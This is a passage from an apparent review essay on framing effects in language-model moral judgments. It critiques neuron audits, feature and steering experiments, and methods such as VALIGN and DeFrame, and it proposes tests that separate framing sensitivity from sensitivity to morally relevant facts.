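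Much of this advantage comes from a single neuron in layer 16. Its description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people, which nearly describes the trolley problem. It appears in the top ten for all 31 trolley variants. When Dasdan and colleagues stopped counting it as ethical, the median position of the first ethical neuron slipped from 3 to 6 in one trolley battery and 7 in the other, and the ethical share of the top ten halved. We can't tell from the description whether the neuron responds to moral choices in general or mainly to the trolley problem.

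Small differences in position also mean little. The audit happened to include the standard lever dilemma twice, with the same words but different spacing. The first ethical neuron was in position 4 in one version and position 2 in the other, and only six neurons were in the top ten both times.

### Which words lead, and whether they matter

The evidence about vocabulary comes mainly from clusters, which are groups of neurons with similar descriptions. In the standard lever prompt, the largest cluster concerned railways. The largest cluster concerned sports when the people on the tracks were sports fans, and the military in the military-order variant. Dasdan and colleagues call this pattern situational anchoring.

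The match is loose, however. The sports cluster already contained 89 neurons in the standard lever prompt, which has nothing to do with sport, and grew to 195 and 225 in the two variants about fans. So the wording had an effect, but a large sports cluster alone isn't evidence of one. A sports cluster was also the sixth largest for a question about abortion. But in the variant where someone diverts the trolley by software, the programming cluster had only 16 neurons and ranked 72nd.

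The audit provides less evidence about the second half of the hypothesis, which concerns the answer. Of the 31 trolley responses, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 made no definite recommendation. The responses differed mostly in whether the model made a definite recommendation, which it did less often when the prompt gave the people an identity. Himmelreich's trolley tests had the same complication.

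The variants also change facts that may matter morally. Bribing a bystander or deceiving a driver adds a possible wrong to the case, and some people think that a duty to a sibling differs from a duty to a stranger. Even a clear difference in verdicts between these prompts could have been a response to these facts rather than to the wording.

### From a mechanism to a hypothesis

Dasdan and colleagues published the audit in June 2026 and revised it heavily in October. In the June version, they described the moral conclusion as "downstream" of a selection by surface vocabulary, although neither version includes an intervention on the model. In the October version, they presented that claim as one possible reading of the observations.

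| Subject | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 5% share | The model's ethical capacity is constant | Ethical descriptions are about equally common in every battery, which says little about their role |
| Vocabulary of the setting | Dominates the top of every list | Matches some prominent clusters and neurons |
| Trolley verdicts | Identities soften the model's confidence but don't flip its utilitarian conclusion | 11 of 31 responses reach no definite recommendation |
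| The neuron in layer 16 | A candidate "invariant" ethics neuron, stable across temperatures | The rankings depend heavily on its label, and the data support no claim about stability |
| Other models | Two frontier models appear to differ in moral focus | No claim about frontier models |

(Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.)

The revision changes the interpretation as well as the tone. The June version interpreted the trolley batteries as showing that the model attends to "whichever surface feature varies", but the model processes one prompt at a time and has no information about what varies across a battery. The main evidence was a lever-related neuron that recurred in 7 of the 16 prompts that varied the people and in only 1 of the 15 that varied the mechanism. The word "lever" is enough to explain this pattern, because the lever stayed the same in the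 first group and most prompts in the second group replaced it with something else.

The October version also explains that each neuron's score is its highest value across the prompt and the model's response. The exported data don't identify the token where that value occurred, so a neuron for ethical dilemmas may have become active only when the model began to write about ethics. In that case, its rank would not be evidence of how the model read the story, though the neuron could still help produce the answer.

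### Four other explanations

In the revision, Dasdan and colleagues list four accounts that fit their observations without any frame being selected, or at least without frames doing all the work:

- Neurons that respond to the prompt's words rank highly simply because those words are there, whether or not they affect the verdict.
- Knowledge of the setting is part of sound reasoning. A model judging a medical dilemma should use what it knows about medicine.
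- The model compares five lives with one. That would explain why it recommends intervening across different mechanisms.
- Training has made the model cautious about choosing between named groups, which would explain its reluctance when the people have identities.

Several of these explanations could be true together. Overlapping words need the fewest assumptions. The team compared the eight highest-ranked neurons in each trolley variant with those in the lever baseline, and found that changing the mechanism reordered these neurons more than changing the people did (an average distance of 262 against 233). Frame selection predicts this, but overlapping words also explain it, because replacing the lever removes more of the baseline's vocabulary than giving the people a religion does.

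The second explanation raises a problem with the hypothesis. If "frame" includes relevant knowledge about medicine or law, then frame-conditioned computation may just be good reasoning. Dasdan and colleagues therefore define a narrower case, the vocabulary trap, in which the morally relevant content stays the same but incidental words activate features that change the verdict or the reasons for it. This would be a fault, and experiments can refute the claim that it occurs.

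A prompt's vocabulary also can't explain every ranking. The model was asked to rank the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations, which include care, fairness and loyalty. The first ethical neuron came 78th, even though the question is full of moral words. In the Heinz dilemma, about stealing a drug to save a dying wife, the first ethical neuron came third. Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that a concrete choice about harm recruits ethical features more than moral vocabulary does. Their data include exceptions. The first ethical neuron came second for a question about America's role in the world and 37th for a scenario about implanting false memories in a dying child.

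### Features that follow the word "morally"

Automatic descriptions identify what tends to activate a neuron, which can be a word instead of a concept. Liga and colleagues tested this distinction directly for learned features. They used 14 dictionaries, each a set of features for one layer of a model, and found between 37 and 222 features in each that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Swapping sentence endings showed that, in one dictionary, these features depended on the last word of the prompt.

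The same pattern held for the 227 new pairs in all 14 dictionaries. When they ended in "is morally", phrases about harvests and strawberries activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as phrases about mocking a child. Without "morally", the moral phrases activated the features only 1% to 33% as strongly as they did with it.

Liga and colleagues then varied the moral word. They also searched separately for features that responded differently to moral pairs than to pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. Any two groups of phrases differ in some way, so they compared the number of these features with the number that separated two of the non-moral standards from the other two. The last column gives the number of dictionaries in which more features separated moral from non-moral pairs than separated the two non-moral groups.

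| Prompt | Activation of the original features, relative to "is morally" | Dictionaries in which moral pairs stand out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "… is morally" | 100% | 12 of 14 |
| "… is ethically" | About 80% | 7 of 14 |
| "… is socially" | About half | 2 of 14 |
| "… is logically" | About a third | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, … is" | Hardly more than with no such word | 9 of 14 |
| "… is" | Very low | 3 of 14 |

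Starting a prompt with "Morally speaking" hardly activates the features that respond to the moral word itself, because the prompt ends in "is". But it makes moral pairs stand out in most of the dictionaries, so a moral word at the start of a prompt seems to change how the model represents what follows. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that a word selects a frame.

It may also reflect how naturally "morally" fits the phrase before it. The word suits a phrase about mocking a child but sounds odd after one about a harvest, and Liga and colleagues' tests couldn't fully separate this from an effect of moral content. Adding the word also changes the question, so a different answer wouldn't be a framing effect in the strict sense. Although the dictionaries reconstruct individual prompts fairly well, they miss most of the difference between the better and worse versions of a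 pair, so they could lack features that matter for the verdict.

### A moral category with a small effect

The models could usually tell which standard applied even when the prompt didn't name it, which they should struggle to do if they had only vocabulary to work with. Liga and colleagues gave each of 14 models five worked examples, then asked it to complete phrases followed by "is a matter of". The models gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, while guessing would match it for 20%.

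The information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which estimates from the hidden state at one layer which words the model is likely to produce. It works like the logit lens but also approximates the effect of the remaining layers. After phrases that ended in a plain "is", the estimated probability of words like "morality" separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms almost perfectly.

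To test whether the verdict depends on this information, the researchers used the lens to find the direction for the moral words, then removed it from the hidden state or swapped it for the direction of another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%. The preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. The researchers built the direction from the category words without using the test pairs, so the result can't come from selecting components that happened to work on those pairs.

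That is causal evidence that a moral category contributes to moral verdicts, but it contributes much less than the ten general evaluation heads, which the models use for morality, manners and prudence alike.

A category such as "moral" could still just summarize typical words. For example, moral phrases mention strangers and children more often, and prudential ones mention tents more often. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 23 sets of twins that share a scenario and nearly all their words. In one set, somebody drives off without fastening their child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, or their own, which is mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time.

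The classifier probably doesn't rely on the setting's vocabulary, since both twins take place in the same car. It may still rely on something simpler than a moral concept, such as whether the phrase mentions another person. Liga and colleagues had found neurons in four Llama models that affected moral pairs but not other norms. Removing those neurons weakened the judgment of both twins by about the same amount, so the neurons evidently responded to the unfastened seatbelt, regardless of who was at risk. The models therefore contain both kinds of information, and a component that seems to represent a moral concept on ordinary prompts may actually represent the situation.

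### Rules, consequences and the words that mark them

Shi's experiments with rule and outcome questions test whether a model represents the style of a moral question separately from the verdict. The questions in the main set vary in both style and the verdict, acceptable or unacceptable, that the source benchmark gives the act. The training set has 180 questions for each of the four combinations of style and verdict.

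In each of the three models, one direction tracked the style of the question and another tracked the benchmark's verdict, a pattern Shi calls a double dissociation. The style direction had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.98 with style and no more than 0.03 with the verdict.

The separation is less informative than it looks because acceptable and unacceptable acts were equally common in both styles, so a classifier trained to recognise style had no reason to learn the verdict too. The second direction also isn't quite the model's own verdict. On the held-out benchmark questions, a probe for the correct label was right every time, while Qwen2.5 7B answered only 61% correctly. Either the model represented the right answer and failed to use it, or something in the wording revealed the label.

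The evidence is better on whether the style direction encodes a way of reasoning or a set of phrases, and it mostly points to phrases. A classifier that only counted words also recognised the style of every held-out question. Shi then trained the style probe on three of the four sources of questions and tested it on the fourth. It was right 90% to 100% of the time for three sources, but only 52% of the time, about chance, for the one where both styles began with the same words ("Given that…"). On the 32 newly written questions, where a keyword detector had beaten the probe, two word-counting classifiers did worse than both (44% and 50%).

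Shi's steering of Qwen showed that a direction that mostly reflects phrasing can still affect the verdict. On acceptable acts, steering towards the outcome style raised the verdict gap by 2.0 for rule questions and lowered it by 0.6 for outcome questions. A vector that only made the model more approving would have raised both. Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the outcomes call for opposite answers. On these, steering corrected errors on the rule questions and did not change the judgments on outcome questions, although ten pairs is a very small sample.

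This comes closer to showing frame-conditioned computation than anything in the audit, because intervening on the style of the question changed the answer. But the rule questions add a norm, so their style is relevant to the answer. We don't yet know whether irrelevant vocabulary can also change it.

### An experiment that would decide

Dasdan and colleagues propose testing matched paraphrases and then intervening on the candidate features. The football club and the theatre are examples of settings where this could be done.

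The experimenter would write many close cases in both settings, with several ordinary paraphrases of each, and have people who don't know the hypothesis confirm that nothing morally relevant differs between the versions. The model would judge every version in the full set of answer formats. If changing the workplace shifts the verdict gap no more than a paraphrase does, the setting has no effect to explain, regardless of which neurons are active.

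If there is an extra shift, the next step is to find the neurons that respond to football and to the stage, using other texts, and to record them before the model starts its answer. The experimenter would then copy their activity from the football run into the theatre run, and the reverse. Equally active neurons chosen at random would show how much any such disturbance changes the verdict. The accounts make different predictions:

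| Account | Changing the workplace | Swapping the setting's neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary trap | Shifts the verdict more than a paraphrase | Moves the verdict towards the other version's |
| Overlapping words | No extra shift | No more effect than random neurons |
| Relevant knowledge of the setting | No extra shift, unless the workplace changes somebody's duties | Affects mainly the cases in which such duties matter |

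Testing the remaining two explanations requires trolley cases. If the model compares numbers, its verdict should change when five against one becomes one against five, and the words used to describe the mechanism should make little difference. If it has learned caution about groups, mentioning the people's religion should make it refuse more often, even when everyone on both tracks has the same religion.

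If swapping the workplace leaves the verdict unchanged, two further checks are needed to interpret the result. The first is whether the swap worked, for example whether the model now gives a football club as Marta's workplace. The second is whether the verdict responds to a morally relevant change, such as Ivo having already confessed and repaid the money. If it doesn't, the unchanged verdict after the workplace swap is not evidence that the model computes with moral concepts.

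## Can framing sensitivity be reduced without losing sensitivity to relevant facts?

A method that reduces framing effects might work partly by making the model less responsive to everything in the story, including the relevant facts. In the extreme case, a model that never changes its verdict has a flip rate of zero but is useless as a judge. Evaluating such a method therefore requires measuring both the flip rate and whether the verdict still changes when a relevant fact does.

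### A two-sided test

To collect both halves, an experimenter makes two kinds of change to the same cases. One is a reframing, with an ordinary paraphrase for comparison. The other is a new fact that should reverse the verdict, as confirmed by people who don't know the purpose of the test. Suppose two models get these results:

| Change to the case | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict flips after a paraphrase | 3% | 5% |
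| Verdict flips after a retelling | 4% | 14% |
| Verdict changes correctly after a decisive new fact | 12% | 85% |

Model A has almost no framing effect. Retelling a case flips its verdict only 1 percentage point more often than paraphrasing does, compared with 9 points for Model B. But Model A fails to respond to a decisive fact 88% of the time, so Model B's judgments are better. If a study reported only these flip rates, a treatment that made Model B behave like Model A would look like a success.

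The studies below each ran at most one half of this test.

### Telling the model to ignore the framing

The simplest remedy is an instruction to the model. Hwang and colleagues tested several instructions on their benchmark, along with changes to the model's hidden state. The table gives the flip rate for each method over all their cases and framings. VALIGN is their own method.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
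| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to evaluate objectively | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Random noise in the hidden state | 35.7% | 36.4% | 36.0% |
| Instruction to judge by values, at the start of the prompt | 29.0% | 24.0% | 26.9% |
| The same instruction in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

I doubt Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that asking for objectivity amplifies the framing effect. With two options, verdicts unrelated to the original ones would differ from them about half the time, which is what happened in all three models. It would also be strange if a request for objectivity made a model more vulnerable to framing than random noise does.

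Their explanation is that such prompts often shift the model's answers to the original cases too. If they compared verdicts on framed cases with the instruction to verdicts on the originals without it, they would have counted every change caused by the instruction as a framing flip. A fair comparison would include the instruction with both versions.

The instruction to judge by values did better than the request for objectivity. Placed at the start of the prompt, it lowered the flip rate only in Qwen, by about 5 points. Placed in the system prompt, it lowered the rate by about 8 points in Llama and 10 in Qwen but barely lowered it in Mistral. *FRAGILE* reports that anchoring decisions to values in the prompt doesn't reliably suppress framing effects, and infers that the mechanism lies deeper than the prompt. The reported finding is fair, but the inference doesn't follow, because an instruction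 also works by changing the model's internal activity, and the failure of one wording doesn't show where the cause lies.

### Anchoring the verdict to the model's own values

VALIGN combines an instruction with two changes to the hidden state at the final token, about two-thirds of the way through the model:

1. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to let its core values guide it.
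2. A steering vector w pushes the hidden state towards the model's values. To find w, Hwang and colleagues asked the model what values it bases its decisions on and recorded the hidden state at the end of the question.
3. A projection removes four directions. These are the ones that capture the most variation in how temporal and vivid framings change the hidden state.

In symbols, where h is the hidden state, α the strength of the steering and v₁ to v₄ the four directions:

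h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − (h*·v₁)v₁ − (h*·v₂)v₂ − (h*·v₃)v₃ − (h*·v₄)v₄

For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, the second entry represents urgency, and its direction is the only one to remove. If h = (3, 4) and αw = (2, 0), adding them gives h* = (5, 4), and removing the urgency direction then gives h′ = (5, 0). This removes the 4 whether the urgency came from a phrase like "right now" or from a patient who will die within minutes.

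Hwang and colleagues tested most combinations of the three parts on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the flip rates.

| Parts in use | Value-tinted | Temporal | Vivid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Instruction to judge by values | 32.7% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Instruction and steering | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Instruction and projection | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Steering and projection | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
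| All three | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

Steering helped a great deal with value-tinted narration, but it more than doubled the flips after temporal framing. Much of the projection's apparent benefit in the full method therefore comes from undoing the harm caused by steering. For vivid framing, the instruction alone did better than all three parts together. In Qwen, the instruction alone produced a 10.3-point reduction, compared with 11.2 points for the full method.

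Hwang and colleagues built the projection without any value-tinted examples, so its effect on value-tinted flips is also a rough test of whether it generalises to unseen kinds of framing. There is little sign that it does. Adding it to the instruction lowered these flips by only 4 points, and adding it to both the instruction and steering raised them by about 1. The full method reduced flips from 28.1% to 15.7% when value-tinted and vivid narration were combined, but both kinds were already in the benchmark.

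VALIGN probably makes Llama's verdicts more stable in general, rather than specifically less sensitive to framing. After VALIGN, value-tinted narration flipped 12.8% of verdicts, while a plain paraphrase had flipped 18.0% before it. We can't tell how much of the framing effect remains without knowing how often a plain paraphrase flips the treated model's verdicts.

VALIGN's effect on accuracy varies widely. Two parts of the benchmark have official right answers, and Hwang and colleagues compared accuracy on the framed cases with and without VALIGN.

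| Cases | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role conflicts, value-tinted | 48.1% (−7.9) | 42.1% (−18.8) | 62.4% (+5.6) |
| Role conflicts, temporal | 50.4% (−14.3) | 62.4% (−0.4) | 71.4% (+16.5) |
| Triage, temporal | 50.0% (+0.2) | 52.5% (+6.7) | 54.2% (+4.2) |
| Triage, vivid | 50.0% (+8.2) | 53.0% (+1.8) | 45.8% (+2.3) |

Llama's flips fell the most, and its accuracy ended up close to chance. The benchmark includes each case with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50% and never flip. Llama may not have done this, but its results are a reason to test whether it still responds to relevant facts. Hwang and colleagues did not add such facts to the cases.

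A model can also flip less often and still be sensitive to framing. VALIGN reduced Llama 3.1 70B's flip rate from 86.1% to 38.2%, but the average change in the model's answer probabilities after temporal framing roughly doubled.

VALIGN's success doesn't show that framing normally works through the directions VALIGN changes. Its parts interact, one of them is an ordinary instruction, and the steadier answers could come from the model becoming less responsive in general.

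### Turning sensitivity to context up or down

Sauter and Schirmer looked for a way to control how strongly a model responds to added context, such as the fact that the victim is a family member. They suggest that a legal assistant might need to be less sensitive to such context than a personal assistant.

They used Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of scenarios, one with the added context and one without, they took the difference between the hidden states at the final token. They averaged these differences into a vector, giving more weight to pairs in which the context had made rule-breaking more likely and no weight to the rest. They then multiplied this vector by a number from −5 to +5, added it to the hidden state, and rescaled the result to the hidden state's original length.

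On 32 new scenarios, positive multiples of the vector increased the effect of the context and negative multiples reduced it. The negative end overcorrected, with the average shift passing zero, so a fact that had made the model more willing to break a rule now seemed to make it less willing. For explicit benefits, a system prompt that told the model to disregard the context had a stronger effect than the vector, but this was not true for vivid suffering or close relationships.

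The vector may not encode sensitivity to context at all. Sauter and Schirmer built it from cases where context favoured breaking a rule, so it could simply push the model for or against rule-breaking. The test for reduced sensitivity doesn't separate these, because they steered the version with added context and left the original alone. Suppose the model breaks the rule with probability 0.30 in the original and 0.42 with the context. A general push against rule-breaking that lowers both by 0.12 has this effect:

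| | Original | With context | Apparent effect of the context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| Steering the context version only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Steering both versions | 0.18 | 0.30 | +0.12 |

The model is exactly as sensitive as before, although the middle row suggests that it is no longer sensitive. Steering both versions would settle the question.

The new scenarios used the same three kinds of context as the training scenarios, so they didn't test whether the steering works on other kinds. The steering lowered scores by 1 to 3 percentage points on benchmarks of general knowledge, language and ethics. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't include morally irrelevant changes for comparison. Their result shows that steering along a single direction can change how context affects a model's verdict, whereas steering along an average framing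 direction had barely worked in Gemma. But it doesn't show that steering can reduce the effect of framing without also reducing the effect of facts.

### Fixing the balance between moral theories

Another approach is to control which moral theory a model reasons from, in the hope that a consistent theory gives consistent verdicts. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) develops such a control for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules.

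They first looked for attention heads whose output predicted the right answers to both utilitarian and deontological questions. They then looked for feed-forward units whose weights aligned with the output vector for each theory's name. In layers where the two theories shared heads but used different units, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units of the unwanted theory.

The table shows how this changed the probability of "utilitarianism" relative to "deontology" when the models named the theory behind their answer. The test used 495 summarised posts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts.

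| Intervention | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Yi 1.5 6B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.5% | 80.9% | 58.1% |
| Block deontology | 83.5% | 61.0% | 89.1% |
| Block utilitarianism | 19.6% | 15.5% | 15.8% |

Blocking worked in both directions for Llama and Yi. Blocking deontology in Vicuna made the model less utilitarian, which is the opposite of the intended effect, though Yuan and colleagues call it a milder response.

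For finer control, they extracted one direction for each theory, u and d, and changed the hidden state just enough to satisfy

d·h′ − u·h′ = (1/k) × log(α_D / α_U)

where α_U and α_D are the desired shares of the two theories and k is a scaling constant. With k = 1 and a target of 80% utilitarianism, the right-hand side is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. This gave much better control than an instruction stating the desired shares. Averaged over 11 targets from 0% to 100%, the result missed the target by 2.2 points in Llama and 4.7 in Vicuna, compared with 15.1 and 17.4 for the instruction.

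Using this method against framing also risks removing sensitivity to relevant facts, because the left-hand side of the equation takes the same value for every story. Sympathetic and condemning tellings of a story would both get −1.39, and so would a theft by a starving man and a theft for fun. At that point, the method erases any difference that this combination of directions had carried, whether it came from wording or from facts. Other directions and later layers may still carry the difference, so the verdict could remain sensitive to both.

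Yuan and colleagues did not test whether verdicts stayed the same under reframing. Their main measure concerns the name of the theory rather than the verdict, and a utilitarian and a deontologist can both approve of Marta's report. They also selected units by their alignment with a word and then measured how often the model produced that word, which is somewhat circular, although they report that human evaluation supported the method too. General abilities declined very little in most settings but dropped notably in Vicuna and Yi when the target was strongly deontological.

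The blocking experiment is causal evidence that the connections influence which theory a model names. Testing whether a loaded word like "snitched" acts through the same connections would require framed pairs.

### Showing the model the opposite framing

DeFrame, a method from research on social bias, needs no access to the model's internals. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DEFRAME*, observed that a model may reject the claim that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men. Their method calls the model four times. The model answers the question, rewrites it in the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer.

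On BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, DeFrame reduced the gap between a model's bias scores on positively and negatively worded questions by an average of 92% across eight models. It reduced the bias score itself by an average of 93%.

Those figures come from questions where the story doesn't contain the answer, so "Unknown" is always correct. A model that answered "Unknown" to everything would get a perfect score. BBQ also contains questions with enough information for a definite answer, and accuracy on these would show whether the model still uses relevant facts.

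It is also unclear how much the opposite framing contributes. The table below shows the size of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B as Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time. The last column gives the percentage of harmful replies to open-ended questions from a different benchmark.

| Steps | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
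| Add revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Add the guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Add the opposite framing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The opposite framing made a clear difference only for disability. Simply asking the model to revise its answer had already removed most of the gap for disability and race. The gap is a difference between averages, so it can be close to zero while individual answers still change in opposite directions.

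DeFrame handles only positive and negative wording, the contrast Lim and colleagues tested it on. It could be adapted to moral cases by giving the model both versions of Marta's story and asking it to list the shared facts before it decides. That might reduce the influence of the word "snitched", but the model could also discard a relevant fact because only one version mentioned it. If the adapted method worked, it would show that comparing the versions can correct the verdict, but not what had shifted it.

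### Checking a model from the outside

An auditor without access to a model's internals can still run the two-sided test. The method is to cross the framings, which means combining every telling with the eight forms of the question described earlier, four that ask about approval and four about opposition. The auditor adds a paraphrase, two slanted tellings and a relevant new fact, and runs every combination in a fresh session. The results might look like this, with each figure giving the share of answers that support Marta's report:

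| Telling | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 72% | 66% |
| Neutral, paraphrased | 70% | 63% |
| Sympathetic | 85% | 80% |
| Condemning | 44% | 37% |
| Neutral, but Ivo had already confessed and repaid the money | 41% | 35% |

The first four rows are meant to contain the same facts, yet support ranges from 37% to 85%, and the majority verdict reverses. The paraphrase moves support by only 2 or 3 points, so the slanted tellings cause most of the spread. The last row shows that the model responds to a relevant fact, which lowers support by about 31 points. But the condemning telling lowers support by nearly as much, about 29 points, which is a serious fault.

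The auditor should report this spread, not just an average. The first four rows average 65%, which looks like moderate support and hides the reversal. The average also depends on which versions the auditor includes, since a second condemning version would lower it.

Chance variation limits what such a table can show. With 20 runs of each prompt, each cell contains 80 answers and has a margin of error of up to 11 points, so the 6-point difference between the two questions in the first row could be due to chance. The gap between the highest and lowest figures also tends to grow as an auditor adds more versions, even if none of them has a real effect. A fair comparison therefore uses as many paraphrases as slanted versions. A general claim about a model also needs many cases, including close calls.

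Someone who wants advice about a quarrel can do a smaller version of this by describing the quarrel in two separate chats, once in their own words and once as the other person would tell it. If the verdicts differ, they can compare the facts in the two accounts. A fact that appears in only one account may justify the difference. If the accounts differ only in words like "snitched", neither verdict is very trustworthy.
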